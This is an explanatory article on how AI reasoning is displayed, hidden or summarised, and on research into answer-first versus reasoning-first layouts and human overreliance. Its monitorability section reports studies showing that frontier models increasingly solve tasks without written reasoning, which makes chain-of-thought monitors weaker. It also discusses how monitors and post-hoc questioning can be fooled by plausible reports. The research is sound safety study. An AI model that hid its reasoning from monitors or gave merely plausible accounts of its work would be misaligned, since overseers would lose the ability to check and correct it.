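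The reasoning summary is optional, and the available level of detail depends on the model. JD42 reported on OpenAI's developer forum, in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, that requests for a short summary had begun to come back empty. An empty summary is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't reason.

By default, Claude 5 and later models think before replying, and Anthropic omits the text of that thinking. Developers who want a readable version have to request a summary. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a response from Claude Opus 5 can begin with one or more thinking blocks, each with an empty text field and a signature, followed by the reply. Older programs that treat the first block as the reply stop working. Anthropic encrypts the thinking blocks, and developers send them back with each new turn so that the model keeps its full context.

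*Beyond Training* reports that Google's Vertex AI platform displays the thinking process next to the response in Agent Studio, a developer console. People who use the finished app don't necessarily see it. In general, the company that runs the model can read the most, the developer can read less, and the user sees whatever the developer passes on.

### A prompt that undid the reasoning

None of these settings fixes the order inside the reply, which depends on the model's training and the developer's instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) used a single question to test how much such instructions can matter. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

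In an earlier study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this wrong in all 20 trials without a system prompt, but right in 17 of 20 when instructed in a ten-line prompt to work through the situation, task, action and result. In March 2026 Jo repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and added the production prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching system. That prompt has more than 60 lines, with the same four steps surrounded by instructions about style, length and the use of exact numbers. Jo ran it with two candidate profiles.

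| System prompt | Recommended driving | Noted that the car must be there |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lines, mainly the four steps | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Production prompt, first profile | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Production prompt, second profile | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The short prompt also succeeded in all 100 trials of a follow-up check, so its advantage on this question is not a fluke. Jo argues that the production prompt did worse because it made the model state its conclusion before it reasoned. The best evidence is a separate manual test in which the reply opened with the wrong answer, "Short answer: Walk." The reply then went through the four steps, stated that the car has to be at the car wash, and ended by telling the user to drive.

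The main experiment supports this explanation less well than the manual test does, because its two prompts differ in far more than order. The production prompt tells the model to act as a job candidate and asks for 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. Jo blames two instructions, "Lead with specifics" and "Point first". "Lead with specifics" asks for concrete detail and doesn't mention conclusions. "Point first" doesn't appear in the full prompt printed in the paper's appendix, though it might have been added through a slot for custom instructions.

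The last column of the table also casts some doubt on Jo's account. If the model had merely reasoned too late, some of the 20 replies under the first profile should have mentioned the car, as the manual one did, but none did. The reasoning seems more likely to have been missing than late. The second profile fits Jo's account better, because seven of its replies noted the problem and five of those still failed to recommend driving.

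Jo's settings turned off the model's thinking mode, which is the most important detail for current products. The study therefore shows what can happen when a model has nowhere to reason before the reply. With thinking on, the model could identify the problem in its private reasoning and then open with "Drive", satisfying both sets of instructions. Jo didn't test this, and it might not work, because the system prompt also comes before the private reasoning and could shape it. A better experiment would keep the long prompt, change only the instruction about order, and run each version with thinking on and off.

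### Doing more without writing

An overseer who can read the reasoning channel is better placed than the user only if the model does the relevant work there. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute describes the usual arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and the reasoning the other model writes to plan them. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

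One of those properties is the need to write reasoning down. AISI's researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models could solve only those that would take the student about 6 minutes.

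Other researchers use a similar measure, the time horizon. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, "no-CoT" means that the model answers without a chain of thought. The researchers fit a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, which has the form

P(success) = σ(α − β log t)

Here t is the time a person needs, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward-model loss, and α and β are fitted numbers. The horizon is the t at which the model succeeds half the time, so log t = α / β. For GPT-5.5, the horizon was about 3 minutes. Across models, it doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days.

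GPT-6 Astra then far exceeded that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 30 minutes in an AISI estimate based on mathematics alone. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite, leaving few failures for estimating the task length at which it succeeds half the time. At one doubling every 373 days, going from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 would take roughly two and a half to four years. The same researchers' median forecast, made with data up to April 2026, was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra improved clearly on tasks that need several dependent steps, where written reasoning used to matter most.

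OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of this ability to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The lower a model's perplexity after that stage, the better it later reasons without writing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of L tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

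A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. The connection between perplexity and answer-first performance makes sense, because a lot of text states results without the working. To predict "57" confidently after "17 × 6 − 45 =", a model has to do the arithmetic before it writes anything. Training on such text directly raises p(a | q), the answer-first probability.

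OpenAI's researchers also found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. The loop feeds results from late layers back to early ones, so the model can complete a longer series of dependent steps before it has to write one down.

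All these tests measure answer-first accuracy, so they can also be used to estimate how much a model needs written reasoning. A model that can answer a 40-minute competition problem at once should lose little or no accuracy by answering first on the grade-school word problems where the gap was so large in 2022. As models improve, answering first lowers accuracy less on any given question. The written reasoning also becomes less necessary to the answer, and so may be less informative to an overseer.

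A model that can solve a task without writing out its reasoning may still write it out in practice, and OpenAI's researchers call their measure an imperfect proxy for monitorability. But there is also direct evidence that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. In the model card, which describes OpenAI's own tests, the company reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack. Tasks that would take a person days are still far beyond the measured horizons, so a model probably has to write down much of its work on them.

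### Judging which steps mattered

Even when a model reasons in writing, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give an example from a competition geometry problem. Two steps in the same chain of thought begin "Alternatively, maybe" and raise the possibility of an error. The first didn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second uncovered a wrong sign in the position of one point and increased that chance from about 52% to 94%.

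They measure a step's importance by its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning. Let s be the text before a step and z the step itself:

A(s, z) = P(final answer | s, z) − P(final answer | s)

To estimate each probability, the researchers had the model continue from that point 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it moved the probability by more than 0.1. For the main data, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters each wrote ten responses to 180 mathematics problems, with thinking mode off.

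Consequential steps were fairly rare. Nearly every response to the hard AIME competition problems contained at least one, but many responses to easier sets such as GSM8K contained none. In the smallest model's correct responses, the steps where it checked its work or dealt with uncertainty were most often consequential. In its incorrect responses, the step that stated the final answer was most often consequential, which suggests that the model often made up an answer at the end without having worked towards it.

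A step with low advantage can still be necessary. In the earlier example with invented probabilities for 17 × 6 − 45, the model reaches 57 in 85.7% of runs overall and in 95% of runs once it has written 17 × 6 = 102. The advantage of that step is 0.95 − 0.857 = 0.093, just under the threshold, so it would count as uninformative. But the model reaches 57 in only 30% of runs when it has to answer without any written step. Writing 102 has a low advantage because the model would almost certainly have written it anyway.

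One of the paper's main findings is that, with thinking on, the share of the smallest model's responses that were likely to end correctly from the very first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking helps mostly because the model has effectively solved more problems before the response begins. But each of the 50 continuations includes its own reasoning, so a high starting probability may only mean that the model reliably solves the problem by writing it out. Du and colleagues also left out thinking responses of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, which may well have been the hardest cases.

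The researchers then asked language models to identify the consequential steps from the text. The more capable judges beat a simple baseline based on how common such steps are, but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allowed. A model trained for this task came close to that limit on responses with wrong answers but remained far from it on responses with right answers.

One likely reason for the difference is that a wrong answer often has a visible cause, such as a sign error, which a careful reader can find. How much a good step mattered depends on what the model would have written without it, which the reader can't see. So the poor results on correct responses don't mean that the reasoning was misleading, but they are a reason not to use a judge's impression of each step as a training reward, since the judge may reward steps that sound decisive but changed nothing. The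 tests used only LLM judges, and people might do better or worse.

These judges could read the full text, but a developer who gets a summary has to rely on the summarizer to keep the important step. The summarizer could easily reduce two different steps to one phrase, such as "the model checked for errors."

### Asking the model afterwards

Overseers can also let the model finish and then ask what it did. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that monitors did better when researchers asked the model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning it wrote while answering them. If f is the follow-up question and r₂ the new reasoning, the model writes from

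p(r₂ | q, r, a, e, f)

This reasoning is post-hoc, but it can still be accurate, especially if r remains in the model's context. Whether r remains there depends on how the developer handles the conversation. Anthropic lets developers drop earlier thinking blocks from the context in some circumstances. If a user then asked why the model recommended driving to the car wash, it would have to reconstruct its reasons from the question and the reply, much as an outside reader would.

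A leading follow-up question such as "Did you consider where the car has to be?" gives away the point the overseer wants to check, so a model could agree whether or not it had thought of it. An open question such as "What decided your answer?" doesn't give the point away, but it is easier to answer with something merely plausible. Either way, the overseer needs something to compare the model's report with, such as the original reasoning, a log of the model's actions or a hint that the researchers planted.

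AISI wants oversight both to stop an agent before it causes harm and to establish what happened after an incident. A later report, given in answer to a follow-up question, suits the second purpose. It can serve the first only if the system holds back the agent's action until the monitor has read the model's reply, which delays every action that the overseer wants to check.

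## What people do when they see the answer or the reasoning first

A developer can put a model's answer above or below its reasoning, hide the reasoning until the user asks for it, or have the user make a decision before showing either. These designs differ in whether the answer or the reasoning comes first, and in whether the user forms a view before seeing the AI's. Researchers have tested the second difference much more directly than the first.

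### Ten logic problems

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Participants had to consult a chat assistant at least once on each problem. One group saw only the assistant's answers. A second saw its full reasoning first and could then press a button to reveal the answer or carry on without it. A third saw a short summary of the reasoning followed by the answer in the same message.

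The researchers chose problems on which the assistant was right half the time, so anyone who copied all its answers would score 5.

| | Answer only | Full reasoning, then answer | Summary, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Brier score of stated confidence (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

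The summary and the full reasoning both raised trust, but the full reasoning lowered scores while the summary left them about the same. People who saw the full reasoning overestimated their own scores the most, by 2.44 problems compared with 1.74 for the answer-only group. The two groups' estimates were almost identical, and the gap arose only because the full-reasoning group solved fewer problems.

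No group judged its own work well. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was about 0.1 or less in every group. Someone who reported 50% confidence on every problem would have a Brier score of 0.25, better than the average in all three groups.

The lower scores with full reasoning could have several causes. GPT-5, which produced the other two groups' replies, provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used GPT-OSS-20B for the full version. Both models scored 5 on these problems, but they may write differently and make different kinds of mistakes. The full-reasoning group also differed from the others in the length of the text, when the answer appeared and whether they had to press a button. The comparison between the answer alone and the summary is easier to interpret because GPT-5 produced both.

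The study tests the effect of adding reasoning to an answer. Neither comparison isolates order, because both groups that saw reasoning saw it before the answer. No group read an answer followed by an explanation, as in many chat replies.

Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped people because it let them work out their own answer first. If so, the full reasoning may do more harm than the scores suggest. But participants hardly mentioned the button when describing how they had used the assistant. In the full-reasoning group, 35% described mainly taking the assistant's answers, and 21% described forming their own answer and comparing the two. In the summary group, 28% described mainly taking its answers and 29% described comparing. About a tenth of the full-reasoning group found the text a burden, and one participant asked the assistant to "dumb it down".

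### Timing, mistakes and tone

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the timing of the reasoning separately from its content. Their 68 participants saw the reasoning together with the answer, after a short delay, or only if they clicked a button. Each person judged six answers to factual questions, three with sound reasoning and three with a planted mistake in the reasoning. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence, one expressing doubt, or no such sentence. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answer was no, but the flawed reasoning placed Miami in California before correctly placing it on the Atlantic.

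Timing had no significant effect. Average trust in the information was 3.92, 3.91 and 4.03 out of 5 in the three formats. With only 22 or 23 people per format, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

The content of the reasoning did affect how often participants accepted answers. They accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. A single sentence at the end of the reasoning had a larger effect, with participants accepting 96% of answers when it expressed confidence and 84% when it expressed doubt.

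These figures don't show whether reading the reasoning made people more accurate. In the Miami example, the answer is correct in both versions, so a careful reader who rejects it because of the bad reasoning ends up with the wrong answer.

### Setting aside what one already knows

Seeing an AI's reasoning can also lead people to disregard information that the AI lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people played hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI saw the same two ratings, education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. Personality fit had the largest weight in the formula that generated the correct decisions, at 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education.

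Participants first decided alone. They then saw the AI's recommendation with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning, and decided again.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra rating (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

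Seeing the reasoning increased agreement with the AI most when participants had better information than the AI. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out participants' private knowledge. People who saw the reasoning may have gained less accuracy partly because it had already made them slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when following the AI was usually sensible, and so left them less room to improve. Their higher agreement in the later rounds is therefore more direct evidence of overreliance.

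The brief version was the extensive one cut off after its first line of argument, so this experiment varied length but not order. Length made almost no difference to agreement, which is some reason to doubt that length alone lowered the scores in the LSAT study, although the tasks were very different.

### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgment so that a person has to think. Cognitive forcing came to AI from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples from those fields.

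Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea with 199 people and a simulated AI. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The three forcing designs were:

- The person made a choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
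- The person waited 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the picture.
- The person saw the suggestion only after clicking a button.

These are the results for picking the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

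The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points on those should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. The averages imply that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, so the forcing designs probably made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

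The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports slowing people down in some way but gives no particular reason to make them answer first.

Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people decided first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who read an ordinary explanation. The researchers suspect that an argument aimed at the person's own choice persuaded people enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first.

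The hiring experiment fits this explanation, since all the participants first decided alone and the AI's reasoning still made them agree with the AI more. Recording an answer first may protect people reasonably well from a suggestion given without reasons, but much less from a good argument. This matters for chat assistants because they can write a rebuttal to whatever the user has just said.

### Clinician first or AI first

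Medical experiments test the same choice with experts. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates along with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the estimates and could then revise it.

The AI displayed a red flag on any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Findings just below and just above 60% have about the same rating, but only those above it get a flag, so comparing the two groups gives a fairly clean measure of anchoring.

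| Share of findings the radiologist reported | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| AI confidence just below 60%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| AI confidence just above 60%, flag | 48% | 40% |

The flag influenced radiologists more when they saw it from the start. Those radiologists reported 71% of all flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed before seeing it.

Accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's output at once and 90% for those who made their own diagnosis first. Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because only about 7% of the possible findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time. On findings where experts usually agree, the group that saw the AI's output at once did slightly better when the AI was right (96% vs. 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% vs. 66%). With so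 few radiologists, both differences could easily be due to chance.

Recording a provisional diagnosis first anchored the radiologists to their own answer. When it differed from the AI's, they changed it only 5% of the time, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Recording a diagnosis first did not take noticeably longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

Two 2025 studies of physicians disagree about which order is better. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud as they diagnosed cases. They were most accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy best, when the AI's advice came after their own diagnosis. With this order, they also processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

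In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either at the start of each case or after writing down their own assessment. Overall scores averaged 85% with the AI first and 82% with the doctor first, which was not a significant difference. Doctors in the second group had scored 75% before consulting the AI. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, although this was a secondary measure. Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with the doctor first, which was also not a significant difference.

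One possible reason for the disagreement is the quality of the advice. GPT-4 alone scored 87% in this trial, more than either group of doctors, so doctors who were better at rejecting its mistakes would not have gained much. When doctors answered first, consulting GPT-4 afterwards raised their score on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Careful checking should matter more when the AI is often wrong.

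The second reason is that GPT-4's second opinion was not independent. Doctors who went first pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but in 48% of sampled cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When GPT-4 went first, its list included all three diagnoses from a comparable doctor in only 3% of cases. The sample had just 29 cases from each group, but the gap is very large.

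An LLM judge has the same problem when it sees the candidate answer before solving the task, and the same remedy should work here. The software could have the model write its assessment before it receives the doctor's, and then show both.

### When checking is worth the trouble

Overreliance can look like laziness or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that it is often a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from getting it right. A simple way to write this is that a person checks when

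p × L > C

where p is the chance that checking will reveal and correct a mistake, L is what the mistake would cost the person, and C is the effort of checking.

Five studies with 731 people in total tested the account. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right. Some saw only the exit it suggested. Others also saw its path, either drawn on the maze or written out as directions such as "left, left, up, right".

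The results mostly matched the predictions:

- On small and medium mazes, drawing the path did not measurably reduce overreliance. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it did, because solving the maze alone takes much more work than following a line.
- The written path was no better than having no explanation, since following it took about as much effort as solving the maze.
- When the path turned blue at the point where it illegally crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
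- Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance.

The two bonuses illustrate the inequality. Suppose a person expects the AI to be wrong on one maze in four and is sure to find the right exit by checking. Checking is then worth 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 cents with the high bonus and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 cents with the low one, which is probably too little for most people to trace a path through a large maze.

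The radiologists behaved similarly. Those who saw the AI's output from the start reported 76% of the non-urgent findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. A mistake on a critical finding could kill the animal, so the radiologists probably looked more carefully for these regardless of what the AI had flagged.

From this account, Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that people would overrely on an AI more when its explanations took more effort to read, and their results confirmed it. Fernandes and colleagues read the account as predicting less overreliance in that case, so they present their results as evidence against it. But long reasoning that is hard to check should lead people to rely on the AI, and many participants said that they simply took its answers.

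Checking was unusually rewarding in the maze experiments because the AI's path went through a wall whenever it was wrong. Anyone who followed the path was sure to find the mistake. Errors in a language model's reasoning can be less obvious. The reasoning may rest on a false claim that the reader doesn't recognize as false, or leave out a consideration that would change the conclusion. Such errors lower p and therefore the value of reading the reasoning.

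### What this predicts about the layout

Putting the answer first should help when the answer is easy to check. A reader can confirm that 17 × 6 − 45 is 57 by calculating backwards, without reading the model's working, and a programmer can run a function against existing tests. In such cases, putting the reasoning first only delays the check. Answer-first order should also suit readers who already have their own answer, because they can see at once whether the model's answer differs from theirs and focus on the difference.

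Putting the answer first is more likely to invite acceptance when checking it means redoing the work, as with a recommendation about which applicant to hire. A busy reader can easily take the answer and move on, especially since a mistake may hurt the applicant rather than the reader. A confident opening may make this worse by lowering the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, much as the confident closing sentence increased acceptance in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

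Moving the reasoning above the answer would not solve this by itself, because the reader can skip to the end. It might help if reading in order led people to form their own view, but few participants in the LSAT study described doing so with the full reasoning. Making the explanation easier to check is more promising, for example by quoting the sentence in a document that supports each claim or by marking the relevant part of an image. An answer with one or two checkable pieces of evidence directly below it should be easier to reject than the same answer after three pages of reasoning.

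None of these experiments showed people the same answer and explanation in both orders, so these remain predictions. A direct test would change only the order, and would include some questions whose answers are easy to check and some whose answers are not.

### Liking, trusting and being right

People's opinions of a design are a poor guide to how well they do with it. In the meal experiment, participants who liked or trusted the system more did worse on the questions it got wrong. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). The radiologists who diagnosed first found the AI less useful than those who saw it at once. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 96% of one group and 98% of the other enjoyed working with the AI, so asking the doctors which version they liked would not have helped anyone choose.

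In the LSAT study, people found the assistant more interesting and enjoyable to use when they saw any reasoning. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated it 0.73 with the answer alone and about 1.3 with either the full reasoning or the summary. Ratings of workload and ease of use barely differed, so the people who saw the full reasoning did not seem to notice that it wasn't helping them. Those who enjoyed the assistant more also tended to overestimate their scores more. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people take a pleasant, fluent exchange as a sign that they are doing well. Because they measured enjoyment after the task, it is equally possible that people enjoyed the assistant more because they thought they had done well.

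Participants who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while using the AI overestimated their scores slightly more than other participants did.

Forcing people to think also helps some more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing people high on this trait to think raised the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11%. For those low on it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. The two groups gained similar amounts on the easier half of the task, picking the ingredient to remove, where the share rose from 8% to 29% for the high group and from 9% to 26% for the low group.

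When Sun and colleagues asked what would help, some participants wanted a short summary first, with the option to open the full reasoning. Others wanted separate steps so they could find the one that went wrong. Both requests make sense if checking takes effort. In the LSAT study, however, people who read summaries trusted the assistant more but solved no more problems. A developer who adopts a summary-first layout because users like it therefore still needs to measure how often they accept wrong answers.
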